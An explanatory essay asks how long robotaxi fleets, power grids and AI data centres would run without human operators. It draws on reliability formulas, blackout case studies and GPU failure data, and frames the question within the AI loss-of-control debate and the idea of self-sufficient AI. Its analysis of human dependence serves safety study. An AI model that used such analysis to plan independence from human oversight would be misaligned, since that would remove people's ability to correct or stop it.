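# Can Machines Keep Running Without People? Repair, Recovery and Self-Sufficiency in Autonomous Systems

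## What machines need people for

An automated system is a machine or set of machines that does its job without a person at the controls. Power grids, data centres, water pumps and driverless cars all fit that description to some degree, but they all depend on people. Operators, in the broad sense, are the people who run, supervise, repair or supply a system, on site or remotely.

If the operators of an autonomous system vanished, what would stop first, and could other machines prevent it? Engineers face a mild form of this question when they build for the seabed or deep space. It also comes up in AI safety, in the debate over loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. AI runs on chips, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts that people provide. Some people see this dependence as a safeguard, but its strength depends on which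 kinds of human work machines can take over.

### Five kinds of dependence

People make decisions while a system runs, restart it after a shutdown, repair it, supply it with parts and energy, and build its replacement. Driverless taxis need people for all five. Waymo, the largest US driverless taxi company, has had to explain publicly a good deal about who helps its cars.

Waymo's cars carry no driver, and their software makes the ordinary driving decisions. When the software meets a situation it cannot settle, it sends a question to a remote assistant. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants do not steer, and the software can reject their advice, so their work differs from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a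 distance. Only the team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Even so, a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic light waits until an assistant replies, according to Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator (2026).

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the software sometimes requested a check from a human assistant before crossing. From about 5 pm, requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service an hour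 later.

The next stage was recovery, which means returning a system to service after a fault or shutdown, with or without replacing parts. The filing lists 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 pm. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars by hand. The SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with the filing. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops as cars, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. The regulator counts a stop only where the car cannot proceed without outside assistance, so many of the cars that drove on may have done so because a person had answered a request for help (Waymo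 disputes that the help was necessary every time). The 96% figure therefore shows only that recovery seldom required manual retrieval.

A car can also get stuck for much smaller reasons. Min (2026), in *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving*, reports that when a passenger leaves a door open, the car stays where it is and Waymo pays a gig worker to come and shut the door. Nothing has broken and the software is working properly, but the car has no way to shut the door itself.

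Repair means restoring or replacing a broken or worn-out part. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said of its robotaxis that "humans are still rotating those tires and working on those vehicles" (quoted in Burleigh, 2026, *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*). Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports about 70 workers at each depot, in a network that looks after more than 3,800 cars. The workers' jobs include cleaning up after passengers.

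Machines need people to supply spare parts and energy. *Waymo’s investments in San Francisco may be paying off*, an article in Understanding AI, describes a reporter's visit to a depot where a car low on charge drove itself to a free charger and displayed a battery icon on its roof so that a technician would come and plug it in. Charging also depends on staff at the charging companies and the electricity utility. On the day of the blackout, Waymo started calling cars back at about 3 pm, well before the trouble at the intersections, because its own facilities had lost power.

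Finally, people are still needed to produce new machines. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) describes a plant in Mesa, Arizona, where Waymo and the manufacturer Magna fit sensors and computers to Jaguar cars. A finished car assigned to Phoenix can drive itself out of the building and pick up its first passenger within half an hour. But the plant created hundreds of jobs, and it starts with cars that another company built. Burleigh cites a projection by Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, of about 190 workers to make and service every 1,000 driverless vehicles deployed each year. That estimate may well be too high, since a trade group has an incentive to credit its members' products with creating jobs.

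Autonomy in the first kind of work brings little autonomy in the other four. Driving decisions are information processing. A program turns sensor readings into steering and braking commands, and once it does this well, the company can copy it to every car. After the blackout, Waymo added a way to mark a region as being without power, which reduces the number of questions from every car there. Replacing a worn tyre, however, takes a new tyre and a person or robot at the car to fit it, and a robot needs servicing too. Production has the same problem on a larger scale, because the machines that make parts are themselves made of parts. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a production system can supply for itself. For a taxi fleet, that share is close to zero.

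The fleet also gives a rough idea of what would stop first without people. Waymo's 3,000 cars covered over four million miles a week, or about 190 miles per car per day. Few electric cars can drive twice that far on one charge. If the operators disappeared but passengers kept using the cars, some cars would stop within minutes because of an open door or an unanswered request. Nearly all the others would stop within a day or two because nobody was there to plug them in. Tyres would last for months, and the lack of new cars would take years to matter. The first things to fail are also the easiest to automate. A motor on each door and a robotic arm at each charger would keep the fleet running past the first week, as long as the power stayed on, but no comparably simple device could replace the tyre factory.

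### What repair is worth

Reliability engineers describe a machine that people look after with two averages. MTBF, the mean time between failures, is how long it typically runs before it breaks. MTTR, the mean time to repair, is how long it takes to fix. Availability is the share of time in which the machine can do its job, and over the long run, as Adams, in *Formulas*, a NASA reference sheet, sets out, it comes to

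availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

If nobody will ever come, MTTR has no finite value and long-run availability is zero. The useful quantity is then the chance that the machine has not yet failed by time t. With a constant failure rate this is

survival to time t = exp(−t / MTBF).

The main division in the formula guide of the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS) is between operation with repair and operation without repair, which require different sets of measures.

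Suppose a pump has a mean time between failures (MTBF) of two years, or 730 days. If a mechanic repairs each fault in a day, availability is 730/731, or 99.9%, and the pump is out of service for about twelve hours a year. Without the mechanic, the pump has a chance of exp(−1/2), or 61%, of lasting one year and a 37% chance of lasting two. *Reliability/Availability of Electrical & Mechanical Systems* (2007), a US Department of the Army engineering manual, warns that only 37% of a population of machines is still running when the MTBF has passed, though people tend to read an MTBF as a promise that the machine will run that long. If a plant needs ten such pumps at once, the ten chances multiply, and the plant has less than a 1% chance of running for a year without repairs.

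The usual defence is redundancy, which means installing spare components in advance so that the system keeps working when some fail. If a system needs one pump but has two, it fails only if both fail. Each pump has a 39% chance of failing within a year, so the chance that both do is 0.39 × 0.39, or about 15%.

Without repairs, two pumps running side by side last three years on average before both have failed, only 50% longer than a single pump. If each failure is repaired within a day, the average time until both are down together rises, on paper, to more than 700 years. Almost all the value of the second pump is therefore the time it gives someone to fix the first. The Army manual states that after any one item fails, people must repair or replace it to keep the intended level of redundancy. It adds that a duplicated system has twice as many parts to break, so redundancy makes more work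 for repairers even as it protects users.

"Within a day" also leaves out the wait for parts and paperwork. NASA's *Availability* explains that MTTR counts only the repair work itself, while a broader measure of downtime includes the wait. If a mechanic is ready but a new seal takes ninety days to arrive, the single pump's availability falls from 99.9% to 89%. A system can therefore lose much of its repair capacity even when all its own staff are still at work.

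### Where the formulas break

The 85% figure assumes that the two pumps fail independently, but real pumps share a power supply, a room, a manufacturer and a maintenance crew. When one event disables several components, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, single out these failures because they can undo the effect of redundancy. Analysts for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, group components by similarities such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, because similar components are the most likely to fail together.

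Suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps. For the pair without a mechanic, the chance of lasting a year drops only slightly, from 85% to 83%. For the pair with a mechanic, the 700 years shrink to just under 20. Shared causes of failure therefore matter more in systems that would last longer if their parts failed independently.

The San Francisco blackout was a failure of this kind. According to Axios, the outage knocked out traffic signals and mobile-phone networks, and also affected Waymo's facilities. A shared cause also overloaded the pool of assistants. Seventy people can serve 3,000 cars because the cars normally need help at different times. That evening all the assistants were still working, but hundreds of cars met dark signals at the same time, and the assistants became a bottleneck.

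The other weak assumption is the constant failure rate. As Adams notes, it implies that a machine's chance of failing does not depend on its age. That fits random external shocks better than wear. According to the Army manual, mechanical parts such as gears and bearings often follow a Weibull distribution instead, which can represent a risk that rises with age. With a typical Weibull wear-out curve (a shape parameter of 2) and the same two-year average, the unrepaired pump has an 82% chance of lasting one year instead of 61%, but a 4% chance of lasting four years instead of 14%.

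The manual justifies using a constant failure rate for whole systems on the ground that their parts vary in age. But repairs maintain that mix by replacing old parts with new ones. Without repairs, all the parts age together, and the usual formula will probably overestimate the system's reliability in the later years that matter for long endurance.

### How operators can be lost

Unattended endurance is how long a system keeps working after all human attention stops. Whether that is long enough depends on when someone returns, which varies greatly with why the attention stopped.

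An evacuation removes people from one site but leaves experts, spare parts and factories elsewhere untouched. Staff can still give instructions remotely while the communication links work, but nobody is on site to do physical work. If the pump's crew leaves for three months, the pump has an 88% chance of running throughout. With two independent pumps, the chance that at least one runs throughout is nearly 99%. Most well-built equipment can run unattended for that long, unless whatever drove the people out also damaged the machines or will keep repair crews away for years.

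Conversely, when communications fail, the local mechanic can still reach the machine, but remote operators and any outside expert the mechanic would have phoned can't help. This might barely affect a pump with a local crew. A fleet whose remote assistants work in another state or country loses all of them at once, which is why Axios raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking emergency crews after an earthquake.

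During an epidemic, people fall ill on site, at the remote centre and at the suppliers in the same months, so the outsiders who would normally help are short of staff too. Most workers recover and return, but those who die take with them some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. A plant with only a few specialists can lose a skill this way even if its staff numbers recover.

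War is harder to classify because it kills and displaces operators and also destroys equipment, so machines fail more often than their MTBF implies. Outside help depends on the decisions of other people, some of whom want the system to stay broken. Allies may send parts and engineers, but a blockade may keep them out.

If humans went extinct, no crew would return, whether after three months or thirty years. As t grows, the survival formula approaches zero however many spares are installed. Machines would keep running only if they could handle repair, supply and production themselves. Ajeya Cotra addresses this case in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, where she defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, together with the machines and industry that sustain them, could keep multiplying if every human died.

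## A power grid without its staff

Nearly every other machine runs on electricity, so most of those plugged into a power grid can keep running without people only as long as the grid can. Over short intervals, the grid is also one of the most automated systems. Its controls respond in fractions of a second, and control-room staff mostly handle the following minutes and hours, so a grid that had just lost its staff would probably look normal at first.

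### How a grid stays up

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power plants must at every moment produce as much as customers are using, plus losses. The large generators on a grid all spin in step, at a speed that gives a frequency of 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the generators make up the difference from the energy of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises.

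The speed of the fall depends on inertia, the energy stored in the rotating machines. Engineers divide that energy by the machines' rated power, which gives a number of seconds, H. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) puts H for Spain and Portugal at 2.19 to 2.69 seconds on the day of their blackout in April 2025. If an isolated grid suddenly loses a share s of its generation, the frequency starts to fall at

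rate of fall = (normal frequency × s) / (2 × H).

If a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 2.4 seconds loses 10% of its generation, its frequency falls by about 1 Hz per second. European grids start disconnecting customers automatically at 49 Hz, so other controls have about one second to prevent this, too little time for an operator to read the alarm.

Governors at the power plants sense a drop in frequency and let in more steam, gas or water. Over the next few minutes, a central computer adjusts the output of selected plants to bring the frequency back to normal. Protective relays detect dangerous currents, voltages and frequencies and disconnect, or "trip", equipment before it is damaged. Because relays protect the equipment and not the supply, a grid can collapse while most of them are working as designed.

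Voltage also has to stay within limits, and unlike frequency it differs from place to place. It depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing net work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Power plants do some of this automatically, but operators must switch much of the other equipment on and off.

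### What the staff add

Control-room operators spend much of their effort preparing for the next failure. Transmission companies, which run the high-voltage lines, aim to keep the grid able to lose any one large plant or line without a blackout. After one fails, operators have to start another plant or reroute power to restore that margin before a second failure.

Grid operators sometimes have only minutes to prevent a collapse. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, power plants froze while demand for heating soared. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) reports that the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for over four minutes, and that at nine minutes relays would have started disconnecting the remaining plants. Operators prevented a total collapse by cutting off enough customers in time.

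Power plant crews answer alarms and keep fuel moving. Gas plants also rely on the people who run wells and pipelines. Line workers trim trees and replace fallen lines and burnt-out transformers, work that robots have barely begun to take over. Without line workers, each storm that damaged the grid would leave part of it permanently out of service.

### How long it would last

Nobody has tested what would happen if the grid's entire staff vanished at once, leaving the equipment undamaged and customers still using power. The published estimates are informal judgements. The most detailed one appeared in The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, in response to a question about zombies. Its author, who writes as SDStaff Una, has spent many months in power-plant control rooms and asked nuclear operators and gas experts for their guesses.

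| Plant type | What would stop it | Una's estimate without staff |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Bunkers hold roughly 8 to 24 hours of coal, and a critical alarm needs an answer every 1 to 3 hours | Many plants trip within 12 to 18 hours |
| Gas | Pipelines lose pressure | 1 to 3 days, perhaps less |
| Nuclear | An event that requires an operator's response, long before the fuel runs out | A few days to a week |
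| Hydro | Equipment failure, since the reservoir may hold months of water | Days or weeks |

The grid would fail sooner than its best plants, because each loss puts more strain on what remains. Una expects scattered blackouts within four to six hours and a loss of power almost everywhere in the United States and Canada within 24, except in a few rural areas near dams. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also says that plants would trip within 24 hours, for lack of fuel, and assumes that the first trip would set off a cascade. That assumption is too pessimistic, because grids are built to survive the loss of one plant. The article gives no data, so it adds little support to Una's estimate.

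Una's estimate is out of date because it assumes that coal supplies 51% of American electricity. Coal now supplies less than a fifth, and gas is the largest source. Gas turbines need less attention than coal boilers. Una once worked at a gas plant that ran essentially unattended for three days at a time, except that operators turned the output down at night and up in the morning. This suggests the grid would run for longer than Una estimated, provided the pipelines keep delivering gas. Wind and solar farms, which Una could treat as negligible at the time, need no fuel. But most of them connect through inverters, electronic converters that follow the grid's voltage and shut down when it disappears.

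The blackout of August 2003 came closer to testing a grid without staff. Scientific American's *Preventing Blackouts* (2007) describes how power lines in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees shortly after 2 pm. The local control room's operators did not know, because their alarm software had failed. One part of the grid was therefore nearly unattended for two hours. By 4:05 pm overloaded lines were cutting out, and within eight minutes 50 million people had lost power. The day was hot and the lines were already heavily loaded, so two hours is closer to the worst case than to the typical time an unattended grid would last.

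A day therefore seems a reasonable central estimate of how long a large grid would run without staff. There is a real chance that it would fail within a few hours, while grids in regions with a lot of hydropower would probably last longer. If the customers disappeared too, the plants would have less to supply, but that would not necessarily help, because lightly loaded lines raise the voltage and nobody would be there to switch on the equipment that lowers it.

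### Planning for a shortage of staff

Una's estimates are much longer if the staff dwindle slowly. Operators who saw trouble coming could divide the grid into islands, cut off whole districts and disable the less important alarms. Nuclear plants might then run for a year or more before refuelling. Coal plants, with 45 to 60 days of fuel on hand, might stretch it to six months at reduced output. By these estimates, a small crew could keep the same machines running on the same fuel for several months instead of a day.

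Transmission companies faced a mild version of this problem in spring 2020, when COVID-19 threatened to infect whole shifts of operators at once. Control rooms need few people, but those people have trained for years on one grid, and a company can't hire replacements in a week. New York's grid operator had volunteers from its control rooms live on site in trailers, away from their families and the rest of the staff. Other companies split their operators between main and backup control rooms so that an outbreak in one would spare the other. New York's plan covered only the control room volunteers, and it depended on line crews, fuel suppliers and caterers continuing to work off site, and on the epidemic easing before the volunteers wore out.

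### The Iberian collapse

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed with their control rooms fully staffed. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate. The panel found no single cause, according to ENTSO-E's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

In the half hour before the collapse, power flows across the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators reduced exports to France, reconnected lines and changed the settings of a cable link between the two countries. The panel considers that these steps calmed the swings but also raised the voltage, because they left the lines more lightly loaded. EPRI, an American research institute, is more critical in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). It counts over a hundred manual switching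 actions that morning and argues that the operators treated symptoms. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, and both had an interest in who was blamed.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes what followed. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When large plants cut their output by about 500 MW after 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 the high voltage caused a relay to disconnect a transformer near Granada, which cut off 355 MW of generation. That loss raised the voltage further and tripped more plants. Twenty-one seconds later, Spain had lost more than 2.5 GW of generation. The peninsula's grid then lost synchronization with the rest of Europe. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the last link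 to France disconnected just before 12:33:24.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not help. It was designed to relieve a shortage of generation by disconnecting customers, which can also raise the voltage. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

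So from 12:32 onwards, an unstaffed grid would have collapsed in much the same way. It is harder to know whether an unstaffed grid would have reached that state, because without operators the swings might have died down on their own or grown until relays split the grid.

### Bringing it back

The staff mattered far more afterwards, when the grid had to be restarted. Most power plants need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. A black start restarts a grid using plants that need no outside electricity, often hydroelectric stations. Their crews energise a nearby line, use it to start other plants, reconnect customers a few at a time and then join the separately powered areas.

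Spain could also draw power from its neighbours. According to a timeline from SEP, the Polish electrical engineers' association, the first line from France was live again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link from Morocco at 13:04. Several Spanish hydro stations had begun restarting on their own by about 13:30, and Power Peak Digest reports that eight islands were operating by 15:30. But according to Power Magazine, attempts to restart from local plants failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Operators had to restore those regions with power from neighbouring areas.

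Portugal's only land neighbour is Spain, so it began with two plants of its own, the Castelo de Bode dam and the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant. Within ten minutes of the collapse, REN, the Portuguese transmission company, had asked both to start. According to SEP, the dam was connected to a nearby substation at 12:45, but the connection apparently did not last. The Wikipedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* dates the plants' successful starts to 16:11 and 17:26. At 18:36 a line from Spain reconnected Portugal to the European grid. Aman Alliance reports that the Portuguese regulator has since ordered REN to contract two more black-start dams.

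Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, almost 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 04:00, after almost 15 and a half hours. Restoring power to customers took longer. Spain had restored 61% of demand by midnight (Strategic Energy, 2025) and 99.95% by 07:00, according to the Spanish transmission company (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

This recovery was fast, but it had advantages that a grid without staff would lack. The French and Moroccan grids were running, with people in their control rooms. If every country had lost its staff, Spain would have had only its own black-start plants, and many of the regional attempts that relied on those plants failed.

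### Why restarting is harder to automate

Connecting customers disturbs a newly started island far more than a grid in normal operation, because the island is so much smaller. INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout* reports that Portuguese engineers first reconnected customers in blocks of about 5 MW, then 10, then 30. On an island with 50 MW of generation, a 5 MW block equals 10% of the generation, and by the formula above, connecting it would start the frequency falling at about 1 Hz per second. The same block would have hardly any effect on Spain's full grid, which was supplying 25,638 MW when it lost power, according to Digital Substation.

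Portugal had 5,900 MW to restore, or about 200 blocks of 30 MW. The size of each block is uncertain because fridges and heaters that have been off for hours all start together. Rooftop solar panels may also switch on automatically, so that a block expected to draw power supplies it instead. Luís Seca of INESC TEC says that restoring power too fast can cause further collapses, and that it did on the day of the blackout.

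Information is also scarcer during a restart. In normal operation, a governor needs only the frequency at its own plant. In a restart, someone has to know which breakers are open, what has broken and what the neighbouring island is doing, and has to match the two islands' voltage, frequency and timing before connecting them. Much of this information travels over networks that are also losing power. According to Crump, telecommunications sites can run for four to eight hours on batteries, and critical sites with generators can run for a day or two. On 28 April, voice links failed at distribution companies and power plants, though the transmission companies' own links kept working. If the reading from a breaker is missing, a company with staff can send someone to look at it.

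Operators balance supply and demand every day, but few ever restart a whole country's grid, so software developers have little real experience to build on. The panel now wants realistic black-start tests every three years. Automation could do more than it does today. Individual hydro stations already have automatic start sequences, and engineers can simulate the order of later steps. But when a plant fails to start or a breaker sticks, the next step is often physical work, and the substation batteries are running down in the meantime. If they go flat, the breakers may lose the power that operates them, and crews would have to visit many sites to restart the grid.

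### What utilities have automated

Utilities have automated recovery from local outages further than recovery from national ones. On a self-healing feeder, a local line with remotely controlled switches, software locates a fault, isolates the damaged stretch and supplies the remaining customers from another line, often within about a minute. A crew still has to repair the damage, and the method needs a live neighboring line, so it cannot end a regional blackout. Most substations have no permanent staff, but they still depend on operators who work the breakers from a distant control room and crews who visit for maintenance.

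In control rooms, machine learning helps forecast demand and wind and solar output, and other software looks for the next dangerous failure. EPRI notes that these tools typically run every five or ten minutes, and that operators who switch equipment rapidly can change the grid before the tools run again. In 2007, Scientific American described a "self-healing" grid in which computers would test possible responses and present the best to an operator, but line crews would still make the repairs. In 2026, the panel was still recommending that transmission companies automate their shunt reactors.

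ENTSO-E describes the remedies as already technically feasible, so money and rules probably slow adoption more than missing technology does. Automatic voltage control and automatic replacement of lost reserves could plausibly keep an unattended grid running for several days instead of one. After that, the limits would be fuel and repair, which better control software can't provide.

### Would small grids last longer?

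A microgrid is a local grid that can disconnect from the main one and supply its own power. National Geographic claims that a microgrid with batteries, automatic controls, and solar panels or wind turbines could run alone for "days, weeks, or possibly even years". The magazine gives no measurements, but the claim can be checked roughly.

Ordinary rooftop solar can't serve as a microgrid because it normally shuts down when the main grid does, partly to protect line workers. A microgrid needs an inverter that can set the voltage and frequency itself. With one, it doesn't depend on a pipeline, coal yard or distant plant whose failure could shut it down. It is also easier to restart after a total blackout, a process called a black start, because it has few customers and a single controller.

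Weather is the first threat. If a community uses 10 MWh a day and clouds cut its solar output to 2 MWh a day, a full 20 MWh battery runs out after two and a half days. The controller can make the battery last longer by disconnecting less important customers, as an operator would. If it also reserves a little charge for its own electronics, the microgrid can restart when the sun returns. Without that reserve, one bad week could shut the microgrid down permanently, even if every part still works.

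The microgrid's parts will also wear out. Suppose it needs an inverter, a battery and a controller, each with an illustrative mean time between failures of ten years. The chance that all three are still working is 74% after one year, 22% after five and 5% after ten. These figures assume a constant failure rate, but batteries fail more often as they age, so the later figures are probably too high. A spare inverter would improve the odds.

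For a load such as a clinic or a pumping station, the claim therefore holds for weeks if the designer allowed for bad weather, and for a year or two with some luck. That is hundreds of times longer than the main grid would probably last. Most diesel backup generators would run for only one or two days without someone to refill the tank and check the oil, according to National Geographic.

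## A data centre without technicians

A microgrid can keep a clinic running for months because a clinic draws little power. But a data centre with 100,000 AI chips draws well over 100 megawatts, needs constant cooling, and loses some chips to faults every day in normal operation.

### What the building needs

Most AI chips are GPUs, processors first built for graphics that now do the arithmetic for AI models. A server usually holds eight, and cables and switches join the servers into a network. To train a large model, thousands of GPUs work in step on one calculation for weeks, so one failure can stop them all. Each copy of a finished model needs far fewer GPUs. Many copies answer users side by side, so a GPU failure only reduces capacity.

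Electricity normally comes from the grid. If the grid fails, batteries power the site for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators then run on fuel stored in the site's tanks. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. Fans or pumps move air or liquid past the chips, and chillers or cooling towers outside get rid of the heat. Many towers need a steady supply of water.

Cooling leaves the least time to react. Suppose a rack of servers weighs 1,400 kg, draws 100 kW and stores heat about as well as steel does (0.5 kJ per kilogram per degree). If the coolant stops, the rack warms at

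power / (mass × specific heat) = 100 / (1,400 × 0.5) = 0.14 °C per second,

or 30 degrees in three and a half minutes. The chips themselves heat up faster, because the heat takes time to spread through the metal. They protect themselves by slowing down and then switching off, so most would probably survive, but they would do no work. Milder warmth has a measurable effect too. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that midday heat changed the speed of a training run by 1 to 2%.

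### A technician's week

When a server goes offline or a cable fails, a technician walks the rows to unplug cables, press a power button or replace the faulty unit, according to iPhone in Canada's *Meta is Looking to Replace Data Centre Workers with Robots* (2026). Other staff test the generators, change filters, treat the cooling water and order fuel. Engineers, often working remotely, install firmware, drivers and security patches. *TrainMover* (2024) lists these updates among the regular causes of interruptions to training.

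Data centres employ few people for their size. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that puts the workforce of a typical AI data centre at 15 to 300. Meta expects its nine-square-kilometre Hyperion site in Louisiana to provide 1,000 permanent jobs.

### How often the hardware fails

A large cluster breaks down often even if its parts are reliable. If each of N parts has the same mean time between failures (MTBF), the cluster has a failure every MTBF / N on average. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of the links between servers' network cards and switches. If each link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 GPUs will have its first job failure in under half an hour.

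Meta published the best-known count of unexpected stops on a real cluster. During 54 days of training Llama 3, its largest language model at the time, on 16,384 GPUs, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar count for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

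| Cause of interruption | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU memory (HBM3) | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| PCIe devices, which plug into a server's main board | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
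| Solid-state drives | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| All other causes | 75 (18%) | 195 (29%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

(Meta printed 30.1% for faulty GPUs in the Llama 3 run, but the counts add up to 419 only with 148, which is 35%.)

The later job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs per server. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the fall in GPU failures to earlier work on specific faults and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Scaling up is still difficult. They report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, but at the later job's rate there would be one every 50 minutes.

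The breakdown of causes depends on which incidents an operator counts. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted three months of incidents across 778,135 training jobs, most of them presumably far smaller than Meta's. Overloaded processors and exhausted processor memory caused 21% of the incidents, and engineers stopping a job to change its code or data caused another 17%. Incidents logged as GPU memory errors, missing GPUs or disk faults came to less than 1%. The largest category, at 36%, was CUDA errors. The software that runs programs on GPUs reports these errors, and either a faulty chip or a faulty program can cause them.

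### What a restart can fix

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures that can be fixed by a restart on the same hardware from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. It cites a ByteDance figure of 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs resolved by a restart on the same hardware, and a study of a 256-GPU cluster which found that restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. The other 77% of ByteDance's failures did not necessarily need new parts, because many servers recover after a reboot or a GPU reset, and software can trigger either. At Meta, faults in the operating system's core usually disappeared after a reboot, and existing automation handled them.

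Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, for up to two and a half years. Errors in a GPU's small control processor left the GPU unusable until a reboot. In one case recovery took 23 hours, including the wait for other jobs on the same server to finish. Another GPU had a memory error that persisted for 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset. A simple watchdog program could have ended that fault within minutes, without a technician touching the machine.

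GPU memory can make limited repairs to itself. It contains spare rows of memory cells, and when a row fails, the chip replaces it with a spare. Once that part of the memory has no spares left, the repair fails, and Delta's engineers replace GPUs that keep reporting this failure. Loose connectors and dirty optical fibres need no new part, but somebody has to reach them.

Finding the fault can take longer than fixing it. In Meta's later job, 37 interruptions came from corrupted numbers that did not themselves trigger an error. Engineers traced them to seven servers in investigations that took from several hours to several days. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty GPUs. This is skilled work, but it consists of reading logs and running tests, so AI could plausibly take it over long before a robot can reliably replace a circuit board.

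Automation already does most of the work of keeping a computing job running. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, though that count probably excludes the repairs technicians later made to servers the software had set aside. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips. Between March and August 2025, automation cut the average time to check a server there and return it to service from about 56 hours to five, but repairs still had to wait for an outside company to service the chips.

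### Half the chips after 7.6 years

Suppose that 9% of the chips fail for good each year and nobody replaces them. The 9% is an assumption. It comes from treating all 220 faults of GPUs and their memory in the Llama 3 run as permanent, which works out at 9.08% of the chips a year. Many of those GPUs probably went back to work after a reset. With a constant failure rate,

share of chips still working after t years = exp(−0.0908 × t),

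so half would remain after 0.693 / 0.0908 = 7.6 years, and 40% after ten. The same calculation for Meta's later job gives about 3% a year (its interruption rate implies a run of roughly 74 days), and half the chips would then last for about 22 years.

Servers would drop out much faster than chips if the software withdrew a whole server whenever one of its eight GPUs failed, as training clusters commonly do. Better software could keep using the seven working GPUs. Without it, half the servers would be gone after eleven months at the 9% rate, or after a little under three years at the 3% rate. These rates mean losing 6% and 2% of servers a month. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, which is consistent with these figures if IBM counted servers, and adds that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

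Servers would drop out unevenly over time. *AIReSim* (2026) cites earlier research in which a small proportion of servers caused most of the recurring failures. Without technicians, the software would remove these servers early and the rest would fail less often, until fans, pumps and drives began to wear out together. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers 504 GPUs over 55 days, notes that operators withdraw servers that are merely slow or look suspicious, as well as those with broken parts.

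Training would suffer before service to users. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 60 servers with four spares, with hardware trouble almost every week. If each incident had permanently disabled a server, the spares would have run out in little more than a month. Newer software copes better with a shrinking cluster. Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into groups that each train a full copy of the model, so when one group loses a server, the others keep training. On about 100,000 GPUs, this raised the useful share of training time from 44% to 80%.

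### Why the site would stop within days

If everyone disappeared, a data centre would probably lose power before many of its chips failed. The grid would probably last about a day, and diesel generators would typically add one or two more, though a site with unusually large tanks could last longer. Sites with their own gas turbines would probably do no better, since they depend on the same pipelines as gas power plants. Most sites would therefore lose power within two or three days. By then, a cluster the size of Llama 3's would have lost about 12 of its 16,384 GPUs, even at the 9% rate.

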